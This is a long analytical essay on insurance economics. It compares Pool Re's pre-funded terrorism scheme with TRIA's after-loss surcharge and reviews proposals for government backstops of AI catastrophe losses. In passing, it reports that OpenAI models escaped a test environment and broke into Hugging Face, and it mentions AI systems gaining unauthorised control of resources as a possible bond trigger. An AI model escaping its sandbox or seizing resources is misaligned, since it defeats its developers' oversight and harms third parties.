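### A £20 billion loss under both schemes

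The earlier example of a £20 billion radiological attack on London can show how the two schemes differ. Suppose TRIA's terms applied to the same loss and the policies covered it. Suppose also that the affected insurers had earned £30 billion of premium in the previous year and that each had losses above its deductible. These assumptions are invented.

Their deductibles would total £6 billion, leaving £14 billion. The government would pay 80 per cent of that, or £11.2 billion, and the insurers would pay the other £2.8 billion. The insurers would therefore pay £8.8 billion in total, some of which they might recover from private reinsurers.

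How much the government must recover depends on the "insurance marketplace aggregate retention amount", or industry retention. This is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the past three years, and for 2026 it is $58.7 billion. A £20 billion loss is well below that at any likely exchange rate, so the government would have to recover £15.7 billion, which is 140 per cent of what it paid.

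The British figures below use Pool Re's position in March 2026 and exclude interest on the government's money. The lower repayment figure applies if Pool Re keeps its premiums at their current level, and the higher one applies if it triples them.

| £ billion | Pool Re | TRIA's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid beforehand** | | |
| Fund built from premiums and investment returns | 7.44 | 0 |
| Fees paid to the government | 2.37 | 0 |
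| **Paid after the attack** | | |
| Insurers | 0.45 | 8.80 |
| Pool Re's private reinsurers and bond investors | 2.85 | 0 |
| Pool Re's fund | 7.44 | 0 |
| Government | 9.26 | 11.20 |
| **Paid to the government over the next ten years** | | |
| By buyers of terrorism cover | 0.8 to 6 | 0 |
| By all commercial policyholders | 0 | 15.7 |
| **Government's gain or loss, including past fees** | −6.1 to −0.9 | +4.5 |

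In this example, the government ends up better off under the free scheme, even though it collected nothing before the loss. It can recover more because it charges far more people. American insurers earned $327 billion of premium in 2025 on the types of insurance that would bear the surcharge. Pool Re's annual premium is £267 million, and an owner can avoid paying it by giving up terrorism cover.

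At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, the £15.7 billion is about $21 billion, which the US Treasury must finish collecting by 2029 under current law. The surcharge, spread over three years, would add a little over 2 per cent to premiums. Pool Re, by contrast, could triple the price of its cover and still not finish repaying HM Treasury in ten years.

The government's initial payment is also surprisingly similar in the two schemes. Pool Re has a large fund, but its members bear only £0.45 billion. American insurers bear nearly twenty times as much, which protects taxpayers almost as much as Pool Re's fund and private cover combined.

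This result depends heavily on which insurers suffer the loss. If the affected insurers had earned £60 billion of premium instead of £30 billion, their deductibles would total £12 billion and the government would pay £6.4 billion. If the loss were spread across all American insurers in proportion to their premiums, each insurer's share would be within its deductible and the government would pay nothing.

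### A loss of $90 billion

For larger losses, the US government has to recover a smaller share. Suppose insured losses reach $90 billion and the affected insurers have deductibles of $30 billion (again, invented figures). The government pays 80 per cent of the other $60 billion, which is $48 billion, and insurers pay the remaining $42 billion.

The insurers have paid $16.7 billion less than the industry retention of $58.7 billion. The government must recover 140 per cent of that gap, or $23.4 billion. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Sartain, 2025) describes recovery above the industry retention as discretionary. If the Treasury Secretary chose not to collect more, taxpayers would lose $24.6 billion.

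The Secretary could choose to recover the rest through a surcharge of up to 3 per cent of premium. At the 2025 premium level, the maximum surcharge would raise about $9.8 billion a year and take about two and a half years to recover the $24.6 billion.

An attack as costly as those of September 2001 would now bring losses very close to the industry retention. The government would therefore have to recover roughly 140 per cent of what it paid, and taxpayers would gain if it succeeded. Taxpayers are exposed mainly to losses larger than any terrorist attack has yet caused American insurers.

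### The case for charging in advance

An advance charge can make those who take a risk pay for it. Suppose an insurer already covers so many Manhattan towers that a large attack would use up its deductible. It considers covering one more, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 million loss in such an attack (the figures are invented). The average loss is $500,000 a year, of which the insurer would bear $100,000 under TRIA and the government $400,000.

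The government charges nothing for its share, so the insurer can cover the tower for far less than the average loss and still make money. This creates moral hazard, insured parties' tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. The insurer has too little reason to spread its business across different streets, and the owner too little reason to pay for better security. If the government charged $400,000 a year for its share, the insurer would bear the cost of the whole average loss.

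The later surcharge does not solve this problem, because all commercial policyholders pay it. The tower's owner would pay only a tiny part of the cost the tower added.

An advance charge improves incentives only if it varies with the risk. Pool Re's premiums do to some extent, but the fee it pays HM Treasury depends mostly on its income. Even a well-calculated price may not be passed on to the building's owner.

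A fund also makes money available straight after an attack. Pool Re can start selling investments while the Treasury checks its claims. American insurers must pay their customers first and then ask the government for its share. They would normally have enough cash to start paying, but an insurer with heavy losses could run short if reimbursement were slow.

The fund would also survive a political dispute over the guarantee. If HM Treasury withdrew, Pool Re would still have £7.4 billion, though it would have to limit the cover it sold. If TRIA expired, American insurers would have only their own capital, including any premiums they had saved from the past twenty years, and whatever private reinsurance they had bought.

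Charging in advance also makes the businesses a scheme protects pay for it while they benefit. With a surcharge after a loss, a company could have federal protection for twenty years, close just before an attack and pay nothing, while a company founded the following year would have to pay.

Neither government has yet paid out under its guarantee, but Pool Re has paid HM Treasury £2.37 billion, while the US Treasury has received nothing. British taxpayers gained from this, but the money came from policyholders and insurers, so the country as a whole is not richer by that amount. The argument is about who should get the money in good years. It seems reasonable for taxpayers to get some of it, since they would lose money in a very bad year.

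### The case for charging afterwards

The usual objection to a reserve is that it ties up money for decades to pay for an attack that may never happen. Pool Re invests its fund, which earned £438 million in 2024–25, so the cost is what policyholders could have earned with the money, less what Pool Re earns. If businesses could earn 8 per cent and the fund earned 5 per cent (both rates are invented), the cost on £7.4 billion would be about £220 million a year. Businesses that would otherwise have left the money in the bank lose much less.

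Governments can also borrow more cheaply than most businesses. If the US government borrowed the £11.2 billion from the earlier example at 4 per cent and repaid it in three equal annual instalments, it would pay about £12.1 billion in total. That may well be cheaper than having businesses save the same amount in advance. Pool Re's reserve holds bonds. To the extent that these are British government bonds, Pool Re has already lent the money to the government that would otherwise have to borrow it.

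But TRIA does not pass this cheap borrowing on to policyholders. They would pay £15.7 billion over the three years, an interest rate of about 19 per cent. The extra £3.6 billion is better understood as a late premium for years of free cover. Policyholders pay it only if there is an attack, and the amount does not depend on how many years they were covered beforehand.

A surcharge after a loss has another advantage when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose experts agree that an attack would cost the government £20 billion but put its likelihood anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 a year. A fair annual charge could then be between £40 million and £400 million. A government that charges afterwards can wait until it knows the loss, so it does not have to decide which expert is right or argue for years with insurers who prefer the lower figure.

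But waiting to charge still leaves taxpayers with a liability of unknown size. Insurers and owners pay nothing in the meantime, and although the right price is uncertain, zero is certainly too low if the government can lose money.

A new pre-funded scheme also cannot pay for an early catastrophe. Pool Re took 33 years to build its fund, and two of its costliest claims came in the first few years. A new scheme that saved £200 million a year would have about £1 billion by year five. If an attack that year cost £20 billion, the government would have to lend or give the scheme the other £19 billion or so. A scheme that charges in advance therefore still needs a plan for charging afterwards.

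Charging after a loss keeps premiums lower in years without an attack, which should encourage more businesses to buy cover. The effect depends on how large the advance charge would be and on whether price is what stops businesses from buying.

### What a price for the federal cover might be

Congress requires the US Treasury to report on six subjects, including whether terrorism insurance is available and affordable and how much premium insurers have earned from it, but not on the average yearly cost to taxpayers. Using data from insurers, the Treasury estimated that they earned about $64.1 billion from terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, excluding captives, or about $2.8 billion a year. That figure helps show how large a possible federal charge would be relative to premiums.

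If the government had taken half of this, as HM Treasury takes half of Pool Re's premium, it would have collected about $32 billion. But the two halves are not really comparable. Pool Re passes on part of a reinsurance premium, and its members bear small retentions, whereas American insurers need to keep much more of their premium to cover their much larger deductibles.

A better starting point is the loss taxpayers would keep, which was $24.6 billion in the $90 billion example if the government used no discretionary surcharge. If an attack like that happened once every 200 years, the average cost would be about $123 million a year, or just over 4 per cent of the average terrorism premium. At once every 50 years, it would be $492 million, or about 18 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and smaller attacks would cost taxpayers little or nothing after the surcharge. The calculation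 suggests the government could keep the surcharge and add an advance fee without making cover very expensive, unless catastrophic attacks are much more likely than this.

A fee that replaced the surcharge would have to be higher, because it would need to cover the government's full $48 billion in this example and its payments for all the smaller attacks.

The value of the federal promise to insurers is hard to estimate from existing prices. Some American businesses buy separate terrorism policies, which insurers sell with or without federal backing. In 2025 the average policy cost about $45,000 with backing and $54,700 without it. The department could not say how much of the difference came from the lack of federal backing, because the policies without it may cover larger or riskier properties.

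Aon, an insurance broker, told the department that the price of terrorism insurance for property had fallen by about 80 per cent since the scheme began. Aon has an interest in the scheme's survival, and prices were likely to fall anyway as the shock of the 2001 attacks faded.

There is better evidence that insurers can bear a gradual increase in costs. Between 2015 and 2020 Congress cut the federal share of losses above the deductible from 85 to 80 per cent and doubled the threshold for federal payments to $200 million. Deductibles have also risen with premiums. The US Treasury found no resulting disruption in the market. A modest fee would probably not drive insurers away either. It would be a new kind of charge, though, and the Congressional Research Service calls upfront premiums a more substantial change to the scheme's design.

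### Why more American businesses have cover

American businesses are much more likely to have terrorism insurance than British ones. About 76 per cent of American commercial policies included it in 2025, not counting captives or compulsory insurance for employees' injuries. In Britain, respondents to HM Treasury's 2022 review estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of eligible businesses had it.

The share of American insurance that includes terrorism cover depends on how one counts. Policies with this cover accounted for 56 per cent of premium but only 41 per cent of property limits, the most that insurers could pay for property. The large number of small policies raises the first figure. The second had fallen from 51 per cent just one year earlier, in 2024.

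The gap is widest among smaller firms. In Britain, about 4 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses have terrorism cover. The closest American comparison is commercial multi-peril insurance, a package policy that small and medium-sized businesses often buy. Policies that include terrorism cover account for about 78 per cent of the premiums for this insurance.

American insurers charge an average of $27 for each $1 million of terrorism cover when they include it in a broader policy. Pool Re's average premium in 2023–24 was about £119 for each £1 million, more than four times the American rate, before insurers add their own costs. The comparison is rough because the American figure includes liability insurance and many policies with no nuclear or chemical cover, and because British buyers are more concentrated in city centres.

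HM Treasury's fee explains only a small part of why some British businesses don't buy terrorism cover. For a shop with £500,000 of property and business interruption cover, reinsurance at Pool Re's average rate would cost about £60 a year, including £30 for HM Treasury's share of the premium. Few owners would refuse cover at £60 but buy it at £30.

How insurers sell the cover probably matters more. American insurers must offer terrorism cover to every customer who buys one of the listed types of insurance, and customers who don't want it have to turn it down. British insurers in Pool Re have to offer it only to customers who ask. About 31 per cent of American terrorism cover, measured by policy premium, comes at no extra charge, so many customers have it without making a separate decision.

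British owners must also insure either all their eligible properties against terrorism or none, which makes cover more expensive for an owner worried about only one building. The attacks of 2001 caused far larger losses than any IRA bomb, and most American businesses had assumed that their policies covered terrorism.

The history of TRIA is further evidence that the free federal promise does not fully explain the take-up of terrorism cover. The share of policies with this cover rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to about 60 per cent by 2006. The government charged nothing in either year, so the increase was not caused by a change from charging in advance to charging afterwards. It may instead reflect insurers' own prices, which probably fell in the meantime, and the time owners and lenders had to adjust.

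Pool Re's SME Incentive Scheme encourages insurers to include terrorism cover as standard for small businesses, while Pool Re still collects premiums in advance. A sharp rise in take-up would show that a pre-funded scheme can have wide coverage too.

### Raided reserves and waived surcharges

A government short of money may be tempted to spend a large reserve, especially after thirty years without a catastrophe. The £2.37 billion in fees has already gone into the government's general account, so after an attack HM Treasury would have to tax or borrow to replace it, as the US Treasury would.

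The £7.4 billion in Pool Re's fund is better protected because the company legally owns it and the Treasury cannot simply transfer it to another department. The Treasury can still negotiate a larger fee, as it apparently did in 2015 without giving a public reason, and Parliament could pass a law to take the money. A reserve is safest when a separate company holds it and the contract limits what both the government and the owners can take out, as Pool Re's contract largely does.

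Politics can also affect the price. In 2022 HM Treasury supported a price cut that reduced its own income but not its risk. But the American decision to charge nothing is political too. Most of the 18 organisations that sent comments to the US Treasury for its latest review represented insurers, brokers or businesses that benefit from the free cover, so they have good reason to praise it. Taxpayers as a group have a small and uncertain interest in the matter, and they pay nothing unless there is an attack.

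The surcharge has the opposite weakness, because politicians must impose it just when businesses are recovering from a disaster. The Secretary of the Treasury has no discretion over the mandatory part, but Congress could change the law. It has already changed the rules for recouping the money several times, though not always to help policyholders. In 2007, for example, it sped up the timetable, which was easy to do because nobody owed anything at the time.

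In the £20 billion example, a surcharge of about 2 per cent would probably be tolerable, because businesses are used to larger changes in their premiums. A waiver is much more likely after a loss of $90 billion, because the Secretary could then spare policyholders part of the cost without asking Congress, so taxpayers would be least likely to recover their money after the largest payouts.

The surcharge can also seem unfair. A bakery in Nebraska that declined terrorism insurance would have to help pay for damage to office towers in New York. The US Treasury can vary the surcharge by area and type of insurance, which would reduce the bakery's share, but the bakery would still pay something for protection it had refused.

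There is a reasonable case for spreading the cost of terrorism widely. Terrorists attack a building in New York to hurt or influence the whole country, and the building's owner did not cause the attack. Spreading the cost widely also avoids the main weakness in Pool Re's arrangements for repaying HM Treasury, which is that businesses can escape the cost by dropping their cover.

The answer is much less convincing when an insured business creates the danger itself. If a careless company caused a £20 billion disaster and went bankrupt, a surcharge on the rest of its industry would make careful competitors pay for its mistakes. An advance premium would at least have taken some money from the company while it could still pay.

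## What has been proposed for a government backstop for AI

American insurers spent much of 2026 getting permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, much as British insurers excluded terrorism after the Baltic Exchange bombing. More than 60 insurance groups applied, and state regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Several authors have proposed that a government backstop the largest AI losses. Their proposals mostly borrow from the American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and nobody appears to have proposed Pool Re's design for AI.

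### What insurers cover in 2026

The companies that applied include AIG, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. Most applicants used standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for the industry. W.R. Berkley wrote a far broader exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover just because the person suing it alleged that AI was involved.

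An insurer with permission to exclude AI doesn't have to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Most existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default, which the industry calls silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision) was silent in March 2026. Businesses therefore probably have more cover today than the exclusions suggest, but they could lose much of it as their policies come up for renewal.

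Silent coverage can also fail when a business needs it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that security officers who studied the incident told their peers to check how their insurance policies define a "user". If the term means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

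A few insurers sell explicit AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million of losses from errors such as hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million if the customer passes an audit against AIUC's own standard. CFC added AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. AXA XL covers firms that build or run their own generative AI models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT.

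The largest AI developers can buy more cover, but not enough. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Three providers supply the models for more than 80 per cent of business deployments. If one faulty model cost 10,000 insured businesses $5 million each (invented figures), insurers would owe $50 billion.

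Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb, with some strain, a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. That is hundreds of times the limits insurers now offer to a single customer. This suggests that cover is scarce at least as much because insurers can't judge the risk as because they lack capital. A government guarantee would do little to help them judge it unless the government also helped them get better information.

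### The nuclear scheme behind most of the proposals

The US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers refused to cover nuclear power stations on their own. The scheme now has three layers. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared layer of about $13 billion. The third layer is the government, which backs the other two. Congress added a mechanism much like the shared layer when it amended the Act in 1975, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

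If a nuclear accident costs $10 billion, the operator's insurers pay $0.5 billion and the whole industry pays the other $9.5 billion, or about $95 million for each of roughly a hundred reactors. Operators commit to pay this money after an accident, rather than building up a fund in advance as Pool Re does.

Almost every proposal for AI cites this scheme. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in the Georgia State University Law Review, uses it as the model for compensating people harmed by AI. The scheme's appeal is that companies that create a danger must pay for one another's accidents before taxpayers do. But CSIS points out that nuclear accidents happen at known sites under one regulator, whereas a single faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses.

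### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that the government insure AI developers directly rather than through private insurers, because an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns. A company that cannot pay the damages it could be held liable for is called judgment-proof. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, whether its disaster costs $60 billion or $600 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

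Developers would therefore pay before any harm occurred. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a survey would supply their probabilities. In a simple version, if a disaster would cost $200 billion and the survey put its chance at 1 in 10,000 per training run, the fee would be $20 million. At 1 in 1,000 it would be $200 million. (The figures are invented.)

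The survey would include independent experts and developers. Developers know the most about their models, but they have the most to gain from understating the danger. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict what others will answer. Respondents earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

If respondents predict on average that 10 per cent of the group will call a risk high, and 30 per cent do, everyone who called it high earns a bonus. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who considers the risk high will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so the honest answer seems most likely to earn the bonus. This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest too.

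A $1 million bonus would not keep a developer honest if a lie could cut its fee by $100 million. One solution is to make the bonus much larger. Another is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, so understating the risk would help only its competitors. The government would also fine developers that colluded and make sure most respondents were independent.

These safeguards might make the experts' answers honest, but if nobody knows the chance of a disaster, even honest answers will produce the wrong fee. Trout also acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

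It is less clear how a developer could earn a lower fee. Trout criticises the nuclear scheme for basing the government's fees on each reactor's maximum power, which rewarded operators for building smaller plants but not for running them safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. An AI scheme would need a separate risk estimate for each developer, which the paper mentions but does not work out.

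### Spending the fees on research

Pool Re invests its premiums so that it can pay claims. Trout would instead spend the fees on public programmes, particularly AI safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total. If two developers gave a project $1 million each, the project would receive $4 million, of which the government would pay $2 million. If one developer gave $2 million alone, the government would add nothing. This favours research that several developers find useful but that a single developer would have little reason to fund, because its competitors would benefit too.

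If the fees raised $100 million a year for ten years, Pool Re's approach would leave a reserve of at least $1 billion, unless the investments lost money. That would cover 0.5 per cent of a $200 billion disaster, and the government would have to pay the rest. Spending the fees on research instead would leave the government to pay for all of it. If no disaster occurred, the reserve would still be there, while the research money would be gone. But research might prevent the disaster, which a reserve cannot do. A reserve would be useless for human extinction, the most extreme risk that Trout considers, because nobody would be left to compensate.

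### Private insurance first, government last

Other proposals would have private companies pay the first losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers. Developers of the most advanced models would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. The plan draws on Price-Anderson, TRIA, and American insurance for crops, floods and medical malpractice.

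British insurers keep their smaller terrorism losses and pass the large ones to Pool Re. Stetler's proposed pool would instead pay the frequent claims, so it would be less likely to build up a large reserve for a catastrophe.

Cristian Trout, who proposed the fee on training runs, is also lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. He now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if a government took on the losses AIUC cannot cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurers pay first, then a mutual that the leading AI developers would own, then investors in catastrophe bonds, and finally the government. They describe these as options to explore and do not say how large each layer should be.

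The mutual is the part that most resembles Pool Re, but AI developers, not insurers, would own it. Its model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear companies own. The members would share the cost of safety research and press one another to avoid accidents, since a disaster at one company would damage the others' reputations. If the company responsible went bankrupt, the others might have to pay the remaining damages. In return for its guarantee, the government could demand better security and collect a premium, which it might spend on programmes to deal with disruption from AI.

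CSIS also favours layers, but wants Congress to prepare the backstop now and introduce it in stages, after the government has collected data on AI incidents. The law would have to specify which failures count, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could lead to disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyber-attack.

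According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches about $500 million of private cover for AI and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. These amounts resemble the layers of nuclear insurance, which Trout and colleagues cite as a precedent without recommending the same sizes for AI. The size of the pool matters because so few leading developers would share the cost. Five developers splitting $13 billion equally would each owe $2.6 billion.

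| | Who pays | When | On what basis | Where the money is held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Developers, then government | Before each training run | Computing power and surveyed risk | Nowhere: the government spends it |
| Stetler | Developers and an industry pool, then government | Insurance premiums before a loss | Premiums linked to safety practices | Private insurers and the pool |
| Trout and colleagues | Insurers, developers' mutual and bond investors, then government | Premiums before a loss, shared liability after | Audits and technical tests | Insurers, the mutual and the bonds' collateral |
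| CSIS | Insurers and the AI industry, then government | Industry's share after a loss, if it follows Price-Anderson | Layers set using incident data | With the companies until a loss |
| Pool Re | Member insurers, then government | Before a loss | Modelled risk of each member's portfolio | Pool Re's invested fund |

None of the AI plans combines Pool Re's main features: a mutual of insurers, a large fund built in advance, a yearly fee for the government's guarantee and a loan that must be repaid. CSIS mentions Pool Re only as evidence that governments have stepped in before. One obstacle is deciding which insurers would join. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that a pool of insurers whose customers use AI would be hard to define. Terrorism insurers cover buildings in a known place, whereas almost any policy could now involve AI.

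### The American debate over cyber-attacks

Pool Re has had more influence on proposals for cyber insurance, which has a similar problem. A property insurer can spread its risk by covering buildings in both Ohio and Florida, but one flaw in a popular program can harm a cyber insurer's customers everywhere on the same day.

In *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* (2024), the American group Business Executives for National Security (BENS) recommended a pool modelled on Pool Re. Insurers would pay into the pool and the US Treasury would guarantee it. It would cover cyberattacks that insurers now exclude as acts of war. BENS also approved of Pool Re's move to a treaty, because it left insurers with more risk and more freedom to set prices. Eventually the same pool would cover terrorism and natural disasters, so that money saved for one kind of loss could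 pay for another.

BENS left out Pool Re's annual fee and relied on insurers to repay the US Treasury in full over a "reasonable time horizon". That could be difficult, since Pool Re could need decades to repay HM Treasury after a £20 billion attack.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, used TRIA as the starting point for a cyber insurance backstop. Under the proposal in *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025), insurers would bear the first losses and a small share of the rest, perhaps 10 per cent. The government would pay the remainder up to a cap and recover the money through a surcharge on cyber policies. The scheme would cover only risks that insurers already accept, so it would still exclude acts of war. FDD argued that insurers could not price such attacks, and that the government should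 insure them directly or help the victims afterwards.

The guarantee would apply to a single incident that caused claims worth, for example, half of the whole market's annual premium. A board of experts would decide which claims belonged to that incident. This would be hard because many unrelated criminals can exploit the same software flaw.

FDD claimed that the surcharge would make the scheme almost free for taxpayers, but the surcharge would fall on a small market. Suppose American cyber premiums are $10 billion a year and the government pays out $20 billion (invented figures). A 10 per cent surcharge would raise $1 billion a year, so recovering the payout would take 20 years, ignoring interest. Customers could also avoid the surcharge by dropping their cyber cover. FDD's plan copies TRIA's method of charging after a loss, but that method relies on a broad base of commercial policies,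 which the plan lacks.

In response to the worry about moral hazard, FDD argued that an insurer with careless customers would go out of business long before a catastrophe, because ordinary criminals would exploit the same weaknesses. Good backups, for instance, help against both everyday ransomware and an attack like NotPetya. The argument may be weaker for AI, because a developer could prevent most everyday errors and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

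FDD wanted Congress to create the cyber scheme when it renewed TRIA, but the Senate's renewal bill, as introduced, did not include it.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which would work like Pool Re's but pay out after a defined AI disaster. Until then, the investors' money would stay in safe assets.

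The article estimates an average loss of 2 per cent of the investors' money per year. Investors would demand another four to six times that amount because the risk is new and uncertain, so the developer would pay a total of 10 to 14 per cent a year. Five developers paying $10 million each could together buy between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Developers would pay less if an independent index rated their safety practices highly.

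Cover at 10 per cent a year is expensive. Pool Re pays about 1.9 per cent a year for its private retrocession. Ten years of payments at 10 per cent would equal the whole amount of cover, so a developer that could wait that long might do better to save the money itself. But the bond makes the full amount available from the first day, even if the developer becomes insolvent.

The bond also needs a rule for when it pays. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, would be quicker, but the payment might not match the actual harm. The bond could also pay when losses across the industry pass a set total, but careful developers would then share the cost of a careless developer's failure.

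Investors also have reason to hesitate because an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money, whereas a hurricane has little effect on most shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. It also argues that weak demand for the bonds would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers assume, but investors might equally stay away because they couldn't understand the risk.

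Trout and colleagues see only a limited role for these bonds, which supply about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. Someone would still have to inspect the developers before investors could price the risk. Even the $3 billion to $5 billion that AI Frontiers hopes for within years would pay for no more than a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster, so the bonds could reduce what a government pays but could not replace a government backstop.

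### Whether a government should promise to pay yet

Some experts think the market will solve the problem. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", as CSIS reports. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a separate market for AI insurance to grow, as one did for cyber-attacks. The new policies from CFC and AIUC support this view, but policies with limits of $50 million are weak evidence that insurers will one day cover losses of $50 billion. The cyber market also took about 20 years to mature.

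*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates a TRIA-style backstop as the structure with the most capacity for extreme losses but the least near-term political support, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act as terrorist attacks did. It considers mutuals and insurers owned by their customers more likely to come next.

Another objection is that a guarantee could make AI companies or their insurers less careful. Trout and colleagues call TRIA a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The label is too strong for moderate losses, after which the US Treasury must recover more than it paid, but insurers do get the guarantee for free. CSIS is too optimistic when it says that a backstop that never pays would cost nothing, because a free guarantee could encourage companies to take larger risks before anyone made a claim.

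Even without a formal backstop, AI companies can take less care because they expect the government to rescue them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this "charity hazard". It is likely if a disaster would be large enough to demand an emergency response and the industry seems too important to fail. If companies already expect a rescue, a formal scheme could at least make them pay for it and meet safety conditions. The case for a backstop is therefore much stronger if it charges them.

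A government could also start by collecting information without promising any money. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an annual exercise under TRIA, in which the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

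The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, according to Carpenter and colleagues. A similar exercise for AI could show which losses insurers think they cover and at what point their own money would run out. It would not show how likely a disaster is, because insurers are told to assume the event has happened and estimate only its cost. A government would still need another way to decide what to charge for its guarantee.

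## Which parts of Pool Re would work for AI

A government that wanted to back insurance for AI catastrophes could copy some parts of Pool Re with little change, such as the rules that stop members from choosing which risks to pass on. Other parts depend on facts about terrorism that don't hold for AI. The most important of these facts is that the businesses that ultimately pay for Pool Re's cover do not cause the attacks.

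### A mutual with few members

More than 100 insurers belong to Pool Re. The closest equivalent for AI would be a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone, sometimes because the state forces them to. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* ranks this second to a mutual owned by the leading AI developers, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology and could lend the mutual engineers.

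The precedent is American nuclear power. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry. Operators then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), their mutual insurer. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

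A mutual of AI developers would give each member a stronger reason to be careful than Pool Re does. A member that pays 1 per cent of Pool Re's premiums bears about 1 per cent of the losses it causes the pool, whereas in a mutual of five developers paying equal premiums, each would bear a fifth.

A pool of five members cannot spread a large loss very far. If one member caused $20 billion of damage and went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each, compared with about $200 million each in a pool of 100. The four might also have to pay just as they were losing customers. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, not only the ones that had failed.

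Rivalry is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for nuclear power. American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in different regions, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. An engineer on loan from one developer could learn a rival's methods, and large members could vote for safety rules that smaller ones could not afford. Competition law also limits how closely rivals can cooperate, although a government that required them to join could exempt their safety work.

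The mutual could reduce these problems by employing its own inspectors, who would report members' scores to the board but keep their methods secret. It could also cap each member's votes, which Pool Re allocates by premium. Like Pool Re, it could give the government a seat on the board.

Members who share a reputation may also want to hide one another's mistakes. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. An AI mutual would therefore need a legal duty to report serious incidents to the government.

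Another reason to give developers a say over one another's releases is that any one of them could misjudge a model. Suppose five well-meaning developers each have a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is about 23 per cent. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which harmful mistakes become more likely as more people can act alone. A mutual that had to approve cover before a release would add a second opinion.

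Membership would probably have to be compulsory. Large developers could otherwise insure themselves through captives, and a mutual with five potential members would struggle if it lost one. Pool Re lets insurers decide whether to join, but France's terrorism pool and Australia's cyclone pool require every insurer to take part (Schernberg, 2026, *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*). Compulsory membership should also cover models that a developer is still testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

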